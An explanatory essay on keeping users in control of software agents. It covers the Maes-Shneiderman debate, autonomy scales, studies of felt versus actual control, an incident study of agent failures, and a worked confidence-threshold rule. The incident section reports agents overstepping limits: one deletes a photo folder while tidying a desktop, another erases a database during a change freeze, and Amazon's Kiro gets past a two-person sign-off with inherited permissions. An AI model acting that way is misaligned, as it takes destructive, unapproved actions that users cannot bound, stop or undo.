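# Design principles that keep users in control of intelligent machines

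## Software agents and the dispute over who should act

A software agent is a program that acts on a user's behalf, based on the user's habits and preferences. It might file the user's mail, find a time for a meeting, or sell a second-hand record for the best price it can get. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have built such programs since the early 1990s. The survey *Interface agents* notes that many of these systems followed the early work of Pattie Maes and her group at the MIT Media Lab.

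The software agents in this dispute watch what a person does, predict what the person wants, and either suggest an action or take it. Some of their predictions will be wrong, so research on agents has always been partly about control, meaning what a user needs to be able to see, stop and decide before it is sensible to let a program act.

### Two ways to sort the mail

Most software acts only when the user tells it to. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term direct manipulation in 1982 for interfaces in which the user starts every action, sees its effect at once and can reverse it. *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (Shneiderman, 1997) sets out three principles for the approach. The screen continuously shows the relevant objects and actions. The user points or presses labelled buttons instead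 of typing commands in a special syntax. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its result is visible immediately.

When users sort mail by hand, they see the messages in a list with the folders beside it. A user drags an invoice into the accounts folder, sees it arrive, and drags it back if that was the wrong place. Nothing moves unless the user moves it, so every message takes one gesture and a moment of attention.

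The alternative is delegation, in which a user hands all or part of a task to an agent that acts on the user's behalf. A user can delegate by writing rules ("anything from the bank goes to accounts"), but then has to notice the need for each rule, state it exactly and revise it as habits change. Maes's group preferred agents that learn by watching the user. *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (MIT News, 1995) described one of them, Maxims, which ran alongside the mail program Eudora. Maxims ranked messages by sender and worked out which ones to archive, forward or delete. Once trained, it showed its recommendation in an extra column next to the message.

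The extra column leaves the final decision to the user. An agent that deleted messages itself would save more time, but the user might never learn that it had deleted one it should have kept.

### What Maes meant by an agent

Maes and Shneiderman debated these two approaches publicly in 1997, first in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and then in March at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They published excerpts later that year. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a paper on current agent software, still calls the debate canonical.

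In those excerpts, Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Maes began with a definition. Four things set a software agent apart from the programs people were used to:

- It is personalized: it knows the individual user's habits, preferences and interests.
- It is proactive: it can take the initiative, for example by pointing out something the user did not ask about.
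- It is long-lived: it keeps running on its own while the user does other things.
- It is adaptive: it follows the user's interests as they change.

She used "agent" to mean something like a travel agent, who buys a ticket based on what they know the client likes. She avoided "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent", which she thought caused even more confusion.

Her examples came from her own laboratory. Letizia watched a person browse the Web, picked out recurring keywords in the pages visited, and followed links from the current page to find others on the same subjects. It would tell a scuba diver on an entertainment site that one of the links led to pages about diving in Florida. The Remembrance Agent brought up earlier messages from the sender of the email on screen. Kasbah went further by trading for its users. A user could tell a Kasbah agent to sell a CD within two months, starting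 at $12, going no lower than $9, and holding out on the price until near the end. The agent then negotiated with other people's agents. The group had tried Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing an experiment for 15,000 across MIT.

Kasbah is the example most like a modern agent because it commits its user to a deal. But the user sets the floor price, so a badly judged sale loses them three dollars at most.

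### Shneiderman's case

Shneiderman argued that people avoid systems they cannot predict, and that a program that changes its own behavior is hard to predict. He wrote that when it does something surprising, users have to stop and work out what happened, and may be unable to tell what will change next or how to return to the previous state. Consulting users before each change would help, but he expected the interruptions to disrupt their work and annoy them. He cited pilots who switch off automatic piloting devices and people who do not trust themselves to program a video recorder.

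He saw responsibility as the central issue. Someone who chooses each action and sees its result can answer for it, but he said that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents blurs this responsibility. He could point to numerous press articles that held the computer responsible for failures that a programmer or an operator must have caused. He also complained that agent designers rarely gave users any way to monitor what an agent was doing.

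Shneiderman added a story to the printed debate. At CHI, Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to photograph the event, and almost all the pictures came out unusable. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the center of the frame, but Wexelblat did not know this and pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on the poster in the background. Shneiderman put some of the blame on himself for giving no instructions, some on Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps some on the manufacturer for a design that gave no proper feedback. As in larger cases, the automatic part did exactly what its makers built it to do, and the person relying on it could not see that this was the wrong thing.

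Shneiderman proposed showing people more and letting them choose. His FilmFinder displayed some 1,500 films as points on a chart, by year and popularity, with sliders to narrow the selection. Titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained. A similar display for a juvenile justice department plotted 4,700 young offenders by age against the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the display showed that many cases had taken longer. It also showed some odd yellow lines, which his team took for a bug. The lines actually represented young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possession of narcotics. Shneiderman said it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate patterns that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

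Shneiderman also asked for evidence of how long users take to learn a task, how fast they then perform it, how many errors they make, and how much they remember later, with satisfaction as a secondary measure. By that standard, he found little support for systems that adapt to a model of the user. He had somewhat more evidence for his own approach, reporting that people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar tool for finding houses than with natural-language queries. But typing questions in English was a weak alternative in 1997, and it is different from using an agent that has learned a person's tastes, so the comparison does not settle his argument with Maes.

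### Maes's case

Maes replied that the conditions that made direct manipulation work were disappearing. Twenty years earlier, one person used one computer, every file was where that person had put it, and nothing changed unless the user changed it. The Web was huge, had no overall structure, and changed constantly without the user's input. She doubted that anybody could draw a useful picture of it.

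The users had changed as well, from professionals to buyers of consumer electronics, who Maes said could not even program their video recorders. (Shneiderman also used the video recorder, to argue for simpler controls.) People were also doing more and more things with computers. Maes said that in other areas of life, a person with too much to do eventually delegates to a student or an assistant, because there is no other solution.

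In her best-known argument, Maes said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would not want to repair it. She tells a mechanic what needs fixing and does not want to know exactly how the mechanic does it. She granted that a driver who never repairs a car never learns about cars, which is close to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's earlier objection that agents make their users stupid. She accepted this loss as long as a mechanic is always available, because delegating leaves her free to learn other things. She also accepted that delegation means giving up some control, but only over the details.

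The car example is a good answer to the claim that better interfaces make agents unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that agents are safe to rely on. A driver finds out fairly soon whether the engine runs, while a person whose mail agent archives the wrong message may find out weeks later or never. Maes also reported no measurements of how well people performed with her agents, though Shneiderman kept asking for them.

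### Where they agreed

By the end of the debate, the two positions were much closer than its title suggests. Maes said it was a misconception that agents are an alternative to direct manipulation. An agent uses an application much as a person does, so the application still needs a good interface, and users must be able to bypass the agent. She described how FilmFinder could include an agent that learns which films a person likes and highlights parts of the chart. She said that some evenings people would rather wait for a suggestion than use the sliders.

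Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He said that users want a predictable interface, but that adaptive algorithms may do some good "below the table". For example, a driver turns the key and presses the pedal, and the engine adjusts to the temperature and fuel mixture without the driver needing to know. He praised Firefly, Maes's service for recommending entertainment, partly because he could find no agent on its website, only things to click on. Maes answered that Firefly did have an agent, which monitored preferences and made recommendations.

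Shneiderman most liked Maes's closing slide, which said that users have to understand what an agent does and where its limits are, and be able to hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control. He said he might have written the slide himself, but that most work on agents ignored its points. He contrasted this "new Pattie" with the Maes who had earlier written about lifelike characters with animated faces. Maes objected that he was quoting from a separate line of research, on characters in virtual environments.

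Someone in the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits, where a mistake can be serious and time is short. Maes said she had been working on a different kind of problem, where a mistake such as recommending the wrong Web page is "not a big deal". She chose such tasks because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her 1997 case for delegation was therefore limited to tasks where errors do little harm, and it does not by itself extend to an agent that can spend real money or delete files. Shneiderman answered the same question by citing research on control rooms and aircraft, which found that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped them.

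Maes and Shneiderman did not fully agree about responsibility. Maes thought people should answer for the agents they use, but she thought the problem was the same for other software. Shneiderman considered responsibility the main reason to be wary of agents.

### The problem of control in Maes's seminar

Maes taught a seminar on software agents in the fall of 1996. Two of the presenters, Klein and Lachman (1997), listed five design issues in *User Interfaces, Personification, and Criticisms from the UI Community*, a set of slides dated January 27, 1997. The issues were understanding, control, distraction, ease of use, and personification, meaning how the agent should appear to the user.

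They describe the problem of control in nearly the same words Maes used in the debate, saying that users must be able to turn tasks over to agents that act autonomously, but must not feel out of control. This raises the questions of how an agent can do useful work without becoming too independent of its user, and how one design can suit users who want different amounts of control.

Klein and Lachman offered three solutions:

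- allow variable degrees of autonomy;
- allow the user to decide on the level of autonomy;
- allow the user to program the agent.

In the mail example, variable autonomy means that the agent can either suggest a folder or file the message itself. The user chooses which, and might choose differently for newsletters and for letters from a lawyer. Programming means giving the agent an explicit rule, such as always keeping mail from the lawyer in the inbox.

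The last of these fits badly with Maes's argument. She wanted agents because most users are untrained, and MIT News noted in 1995 that agents programmed by their users are only as smart as those users make them. Kasbah suggests a way around this, since its users programmed it by giving two prices, a deadline and a bargaining style.

The slides also fail to distinguish feeling in control from being in control. A user can feel in control because they don't see the agent's mistakes. In the debate, Maes spoke of a user who "feels in control or has control", as if either would do. Shneiderman's demand for measured performance is one way to tell the two apart.

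Klein and Lachman did not claim to have tested their solutions. They opened their conclusions with a remark by the designer Thomas Erickson that too little was known about how people react to agents.

### Four principles

Four principles for keeping the user in control come out of this period and the work that followed it.

1. The agent explains its suggestions. A mail agent that proposes to archive a message also gives the reason, for instance that the user archived the last nine from the same sender.
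2. The user can pause the agent and resume it. A pause keeps the state of the task, so an agent halfway through a backlog of mail can carry on later from the same place.
3. The agent gains authority only by steps. Authority is the set of actions an agent may take without asking first. A mail agent might start with suggestions, then file newsletters by itself, and get permission to delete only after a long good record.
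4. The design respects the fact that people want to delegate different amounts. One person hands over the whole inbox, while another wants help with newsletters and nothing else.

The fourth comes directly from the control slides. Explanation originates in the slides on understanding, where Klein and Lachman asked how to give users insight into an agent's state and functioning. They argued that people can work with an agent only if they understand and trust it. Giving users that insight requires more than a reason for each suggestion. Shneiderman called for something similar in the debate, saying that explanations should be available and endorsing Maes's advice to let users see the agent's model of them.

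The idea of giving an agent authority gradually is older. In 1993, Kozierok, at the Media Lab, described a meeting-scheduling agent that let its user control the "gradual delegation" of tasks as trust developed. The user set the thresholds for when the agent could suggest or act. HyperCard offered a similar progression without an agent. Its levels of use ranged from browsing to writing scripts, and users began at the lowest and chose when to move up. Shneiderman observed that many were content to stay where they were, which is a reason not to treat full delegation as the natural end point.

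Pausing and resuming appears in Shneiderman's 1997 writing, but it is not among the three solutions in the slides, and neither speaker raised it in the published debate. As an alternative to agents, Shneiderman wanted people to build their own small programs by demonstrating a task on the screen. To keep the risk low, he asked for "halt and resume facilities" so that a program could run in part, and for undo to reverse unforeseen damage. He was writing about programs whose every step the user had specified. Applying the idea to agents that choose their own steps is harder, and the principle depends on later work for that.

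### Maes on agents in 2025

In a 1995 interview with WIRED, Maes predicted that people would ask who is responsible for an agent's actions, for example when it buys something its user does not want. She was still convinced that people would not be able to live without agents.

In January 2025, the journalist Reece Rogers called her to ask what had changed, for the article *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* She was as optimistic as ever about personal automation but much less so about the people building it. She called the engineers "extremely naive" about how humans and computers interact, and thought their recklessness could bring on another AI winter, a period of declining interest and funding. She said developers had optimized their systems from an engineering point of view but not at all for "human-design issues". Although the underlying models had improved, she said,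 agents were still easy to trick and still fell back on biased assumptions, and users trusted answers from AI tools when they should not have.

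## What it means for a user to be in control

A user is in control of an agent to the extent that the user can do four things:

- know what the agent may do, what it is doing and what it has already done;
- bound it, by setting limits beforehand that it cannot cross;
- stop it while it is acting, early enough to make a difference;
- reverse what it did.

A user can see what a mail agent did by opening a list of everything it has filed, and can limit the agent by blocking deletion. The user can also stop it halfway through a backlog, or reverse its mistakes by moving wrongly archived messages back. A user may have these abilities over some actions but not others. Filing is easy to reverse, but a reply is hard to reverse once it has reached its recipient.

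One ability can sometimes make up for the lack of another. If the agent cannot delete mail, nobody needs to watch for deletions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes bounding, stopping and reversing as the same capacity before, during and after an action. All three depend on knowing, because a user who has not noticed a mistake has no reason to stop or reverse anything.

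Users may have only some of the four. Erickson's *Designing Agents as if People Mattered* describes an energy system in an Apple office building that turned off the lights after hours. When this happened one Saturday evening, a six-year-old girl asked her father who had done it, and he said the computer had. After someone switched the lights back on by hand, she told her father to make the computer turn them off again, and he answered drily that it would in a few minutes. The people in the building could reverse the action, but they apparently had no way to tell the system to leave the lights alone that evening.

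Erickson also explains why an undo command works less well with agents than with ordinary software. The user did not start the action, so they may not know what there is to undo, and they may notice the change only after the clues to what happened are gone. The system may also describe its action in unfamiliar terms. A person looking for an entry about the fourth-floor lights might find only a record that a power subsystem had shut down.

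### Control, work and responsibility

People can hand over work and still keep a good deal of control. The driver in Maes's car example does none of the repair work but can agree on a price first, phone to cancel the job, and take a botched repair to another garage. Much of this control comes from estimates, invoices and rival garages, and the user of a software agent has nothing like these unless somebody builds them.

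Shneiderman's autofocus camera is the opposite case. Wexelblat chose every shot himself and could have stopped at any moment, but learned of the focusing mistake too late to retake the pictures. Doing every step by hand gave him little control over whether the pictures were sharp.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, returned to autofocus with the example of mobile phone cameras. These automate a great deal, including exposure and compensation for shaking hands, and they still sometimes focus on a nearby bush instead of the subject behind it. But the screen previews the picture, and a user who knows how can touch the point that should be sharp. The phone's user has more control than Wexelblat had because they can see the mistake and correct it before taking the picture.

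Responsibility is also a separate matter, because someone may have to answer for a result they could not have prevented. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another person from a waitlist while exploring a booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, it could not restore the place. The user may well owe that person an apology, despite having had no chance to stop the removal and no way to reverse it. Wang and colleagues argue that whoever configured the agent is partly responsible in such cases.

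Many agents show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. A user who approves every prompt unread is a harder case for the definition. This user nominally has control, since every prompt describes an action and offers a way to refuse it, but whether the control is real depends on why the user doesn't read the prompts. Someone who gets three clear prompts a day and approves them unread has the abilities and chooses not to use them, but someone who faces a constant stream of technical prompts, nearly all of them harmless, cannot realistically read them all. An ability should therefore count only if an ordinary user could exercise it under the conditions the product creates.

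### Does handing over tasks cost control?

What it means for a user to be in control depends partly on how one measures autonomy. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published ten levels of autonomy, from full human control to full computer control. Many later scales followed the same pattern, including the six levels that car makers use for self-driving. On these scales, more automation always means less human control.

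*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) keeps the single scale but defines its five levels by the user's role at each. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. To show that the level is a design choice, the paper keeps the model, tools and computer the same at every level and gives the agent the same request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

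| Role of the user | How the agent handles the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Offers search terms, summaries and code while the user plans and leads the research | Direct the whole task; approve any action the agent suggests |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works on some parts while the user works on others | Edit the plan and the agent's work; take over at any time |
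| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for the user's views along the way | Pause the agent, comment, and ask for changes; there may be no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or permission for a consequential action | Say beforehand which actions need approval; allow or refuse them |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report without consulting the user | Read the activity log; switch the agent off entirely |

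On this scale, users lose control almost by definition when they hand over tasks, because each higher level leaves them with less to do and fewer ways to intervene. But Feng and colleagues argue that developers don't have to move up the scale as models improve, since they can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They also don't treat the fifth level as the goal, and think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Possible exceptions include a closed test environment and work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

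The scale measures how involved the user is, which is only part of control. Feng and colleagues recognize this by separating autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends on the tools an agent has. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator. It may run all day without supervision, so its autonomy is high, but it can do very little. Its user has little to worry about despite being barely involved. An observer of a tightly limited agent could easily be safer than an approver of an agent with access to every account.

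Shneiderman's 2020 framework drops the single line. He puts computer automation on one axis and human control on the other, which gives four combinations:

- High automation with low human control suits tasks that leave no time for a person to act, such as releasing an airbag.
- Low automation with high human control suits activities that people want to master themselves, such as playing the piano.
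- Low automation with low human control covers simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps, and also land mines.
- High automation with high human control is the usual goal for complex tasks in varied circumstances.

Shneiderman illustrates different combinations of automation and user control with devices that give pain medicine to hospital patients. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated device could choose doses from sensor data, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more medicine. It typically locks for 6 to 10 minutes after a dose and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to adjust the dose, explains the limits to the patient, and has a hospital control center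 monitor hundreds of devices.

The patient in the last design can stay informed and can choose whether to ask for more, but cannot reverse a dose already given, which is why the lockout exists. The lockout limits the patient as well as the machine, and Shneiderman considers too much human control a danger in itself. He approves of the interlock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust in flight. His example of too much automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention it, and the manufacturer had not trained pilots to override it.

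The framework shows that automation and control can rise together, but not how often they do. Shneiderman places products on the chart by judgment and lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. Most of his successful examples are also devices whose users can state exactly what they want, such as a temperature or an elevator floor. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a computer specifies the desired result much less precisely.

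The views of Feng and colleagues and of Shneiderman are compatible if involvement and control are different things. Delegation is meant to reduce involvement, and always does. It also reduces control when the user could exercise that control only by being present. A person who sorts mail by hand sees each mistake as it happens and can stop at once, but both are harder when an agent sorts the mail overnight. Limits on the agent and the ability to undo its actions can remain in place while the user is away, if a designer builds them in before the agent starts.

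### Feeling in control and having control

People's sense of control is a poor guide to how much control they have, and it does not determine what they will choose. *User experience of automation on context-aware applications* (Nova, 2007) quotes at length from a 2003 experiment in which Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey compared three ways for a mobile phone application to behave. With personalization, users specify in advance what the application should do in a given situation. For example, they might set the phone to be silent in meetings. With passive context-awareness, the application shows users what it has sensed and leaves the decision to them, so a phone in a meeting would display a message suggesting silence. With active context-awareness, the application changes its own behavior, so the phone would silence itself.

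Barkhuus and Dey expected people to prefer personalization. Participants felt less in control with both context-aware approaches but still preferred them to personalization. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will accept a large degree of autonomy from an application as long as its usefulness outweighs the loss of control. They also warned that people who like such a service at first may become frustrated and turn it off. Barkhuus later described the technology in this experiment as "pre-prototype", so the preference is weak evidence about how people would feel after months with a finished product. The experiment measured how much control participants felt they had, but not what they could actually have stopped or changed.

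Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, varied the amount of control directly. They asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a standardized math test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Everyone learned that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned participants more money.

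The first experiment had 288 participants, who each made 20 forecasts in a university laboratory. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73% did. The groups that could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of their members relied on the model.

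The second experiment, with 816 participants recruited online, tested how much adjustment people needed. When participants could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, and the differences between these three figures were not statistically significant. Those who chose the model under the 2-percentile limit changed its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

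Two percentiles is very little next to an average error of 17.5, so these participants had almost no influence on the result. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control rather than more control, because cutting the permitted adjustment by 80% made no detectable difference to their choices. They inferred this from the choices alone and did not ask how much in control anyone felt. They found a similar effect when the forecasts came from another person instead of a model. The option to adjust by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose that person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

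In a third experiment, 818 people used the model and then learned how far off they had been. Those who could adjust its forecasts had been more satisfied than those who could not, and people limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles had been about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely. In a second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who chose to adjust within that limit, 20.25 for those who adjusted freely, and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgment.

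The small adjustment worked out well here because the model was better than the people, but a designer could use the same small concession to win acceptance for a bad agent. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that limits tighter than 2 percentiles might have put people off, and that tight limits could reduce accuracy when people know something the model does not.

Research on social media feeds went further and tested controls that did nothing. *The Illusion of Control* combined an interview study with an online study, and found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed was not what they expected, users often blamed themselves. The size of the effect on satisfaction is in doubt, because *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller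 one.

Even if the placebo effect is small, a satisfaction survey cannot establish that an agent's users are in control. A better test would be to give users an agent that makes mistakes and record how many of its mistakes they notice, prevent, interrupt and repair.

### What 695 incidents show about losing control

Laboratory studies of this kind don't cover agents in everyday use, but public records of failures give some idea of which abilities users lack. Wang and colleagues collected incidents from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which catalogue publicly reported harms and controversies and together held 3,754 records on June 17, 2026. They searched for records that named any of 98 agent products, had an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

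They then read the news reports behind each record. They excluded 135 records that did not concern a real agent, 52 with no actual failure, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695. To see what the search had missed, they checked 280 of the remaining records and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the full set of unsearched records would contain nearly 230 more. All 23 fitted the categories the researchers already had.

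To build those categories, two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds. They ended with 12 failure modes in three stages. They also coded each incident for autonomy, which was low if the user was involved in each contribution the agent made and high if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. On a test set of 139 incidents, the two coders agreed closely on autonomy (Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and well on the failure modes (0.74 to 0.93).

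Of the 695 incidents, 453 were low autonomy and 242 were high. An incident can fall under several modes, so the counts below add up to more than 695.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance (where information came from) | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |
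| | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

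Most of these modes are losses of one of the four abilities. Users lack knowledge when they cannot see what an agent is doing or do not notice its errors. Boundary violations and overextended authority are failures of bounding. Stopping fails in two modes, one in which the user has no time to act and another in which the agent carries on after the user tries to stop it. "No effective repair" is a failure to reverse. Drift and dependency fit less neatly because they describe how an agent's behavior, or the user's own skill and attention, can change over months.

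All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. In a low-autonomy case of limited visibility, an Alexa speaker recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out only when the employee told them. In a high-autonomy case, a user asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

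Undetected failures also spread further when an agent did more by itself. In a low-autonomy case, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government an A$440,000 report with invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. In a high-autonomy case, the coding agent Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

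Wang and colleagues' main claim is that what a user can know, stop and undo depends on how an organization deploys an agent, not on the model alone. They use "deployment" to mean how much the agent does between the points where the user is involved, whether one of those points comes before the consequential step, and whether anyone can undo the result. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. If the same model had been deployed so that it could only report back, it would have given him a list.

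They use this to criticize four common safeguards:

- Lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure, but every mode also occurred at low autonomy.
- Approval steps can be missing for the one action that matters, or turn into a formality. Amazon's Kiro agent got past a two-person sign-off because it had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.
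- Safety tests of a model do not show whether its user could have caught a simple misunderstanding.
- A long period without accidents can make people less careful. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged on his last journey, a Tesla driver who had used it for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

They also found few controls between letting an agent run and shutting it down. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, Figma disabled the whole feature. Limits that users typed into a prompt were unreliable, as when Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs such a prohibition against its other instructions, but cannot cross a real boundary. In terms of the four abilities, a typed rule may make users feel they have bounded the agent when they have not.

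The case for the main claim is good but incomplete. Whether a product has a recycle bin or an approval step is a fact about its deployment, so the claim is partly true by definition. The study did not compare one model's failures across several deployments. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so an apparent effect of autonomy may come from newer models, newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

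The finding that all 12 modes appear at both levels of autonomy should also be treated with some caution. Wang and colleagues derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, and they acknowledge that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different categories. Some modes also have few cases at one level, with only six low-autonomy cases of "no timely intervention" and five high-autonomy cases of dependency. The two levels are also coarse. A user who approves a plan before the agent starts and a user who sees only a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, though only the first could have prevented a problem.

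None of the counts measure how common a failure is among people who use agents. Incident records overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and English-language news, and omit failures that nobody noticed or that a company handled privately. Neither repository records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Wang and colleagues recommend adding these fields. They also propose the experiment needed to test their claim, which would keep the model and task the same, vary the deployment, and check each time whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone the failure.

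## How an agent decides whether to act, suggest or stay silent

Users can usually prevent an agent's mistake only if they see the action before the agent takes it. Otherwise, they have to find the mistake afterwards. But an agent that shows them every action first saves them little work. Designers therefore need a rule for which predictions the agent acts on, which it offers as suggestions and which it withholds.

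Two rules from the 1990s are simple enough to work through by hand. Under the confidence rule, the agent compares its confidence in a prediction with limits the user has set. Under the expected-utility rule, it weighs the probability that the user wants an action against the consequences of being wrong.

### Predicting from the nearest past cases

The confidence rule comes from the scheduling agent in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1993). The agent ran alongside a calendar program and predicted whether its user would accept a meeting invitation, decline it, ask for a different time, or agree to attend part of the meeting.

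The agent used memory-based learning. It stored every situation it observed, together with the action the user took, and compared new situations with the stored ones instead of deriving general rules. Each situation had 32 features describing the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's schedule for that day and week.

The agent calculated how similar two situations were by measuring the distance between them on each feature, multiplying it by that feature's weight, and adding up the results. It derived both the distances and the weights from the user's record. Two values were close if they had usually led to the same action, and a feature had a large weight if its value had been a good guide to what the user did. For example, if a user nearly always accepts invitations from her director, the sender's name has a large weight when the director writes.

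The agent then took the five nearest cases and gave each action that appeared among them a score:

score of an action = the sum of 1/d over the cases with that action, where d is each case's distance from the new situation

It predicted the action with the highest score. Suppose four of the five nearest cases are acceptances, at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the fifth is a refusal at distance 6. Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 1.28. Refusing scores 1/6, or about 0.17.

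Sometimes an agent's two best options score almost the same. *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 1998) gives the example of a user who files messages from David Fleming in a David folder and messages titled "Hockey pool" in a Hockey folder. David Fleming then sends a message titled "Hockey pool". The two nearest messages in the David folder are at distances 0.8714 and 0.8892, and the two nearest in the Hockey folder are at 0.9086 and 0.9090. The David folder scores higher, 2.272 to 2.201, but few people would want an agent to file the message based on such a small difference.

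### From a prediction to a confidence

Kozierok and Maes therefore had the agent calculate a confidence for each prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d_pred / n_pred) ÷ (d_other / n_other)) × (n_total / m)

The terms are:

- m is the number of nearest cases the agent consults, which was five.
- d_pred is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n_pred is the number of close cases with that action. A case is close if it is among the five and its distance is below a fixed limit, which was 12 in the experiment.
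- d_other and n_other are the same quantities for all other actions. The agent counts n_other as at least 1, so that it never divides by zero.
- n_total is the number of close cases altogether.

The first part of the formula compares the evidence for the prediction with the evidence against it. It approaches 1 when the supporting cases are much closer and far more numerous than the opposing ones. The second part lowers the confidence when the agent has seen few similar situations.

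If the result is negative, the agent sets it to zero. This happens when d_pred / n_pred is larger than d_other / n_other, meaning that the other actions have stronger support. (Kozierok and Maes print this condition the wrong way round, and so does a companion paper by the same two researchers, Maes and Kozierok (1993), *Learning Interface Agents*.)

In the hockey example, the two sides are almost equal, so the first part of the formula is about 0.04, and the confidence cannot exceed that.

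### Two thresholds

Maes and Kozierok let the user set two thresholds for the agent's confidence in its prediction. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offers its prediction as a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report the user can read at any time. It stays silent when its confidence is below both thresholds.

Suppose an agent with a tell-me threshold of 0.3 and a do-it threshold of 0.8 receives three invitations and predicts that the user will accept each one. One is for a weekly project meeting. The nearest acceptance is at distance 2 and the nearest other response is at distance 6, with four close cases in favor and one against. Dividing 2/4 by 6/1 gives 0.083. All five cases are close, so the confidence is (1 − 0.083) × 5/5, or about 0.92. This is above the do-it threshold, so the agent accepts the invitation.

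| Invitation | Nearest acceptance | Nearest other response | Close cases for and against | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly project meeting | 2 | 6 | 4 and 1 | 0.92 | The agent accepts |
| Afternoon seminar | 4 | 5 | 2 and 1 | 0.36 | The agent suggests accepting |
| Call with a new supplier | 5 | 6 | 1 and 1 | 0.07 | The agent stays silent |

The agent's confidence about the seminar is lower because the opposing case is almost as near as the supporting ones, and because only three of the five cases are near enough to count, which multiplies the result by 3/5.

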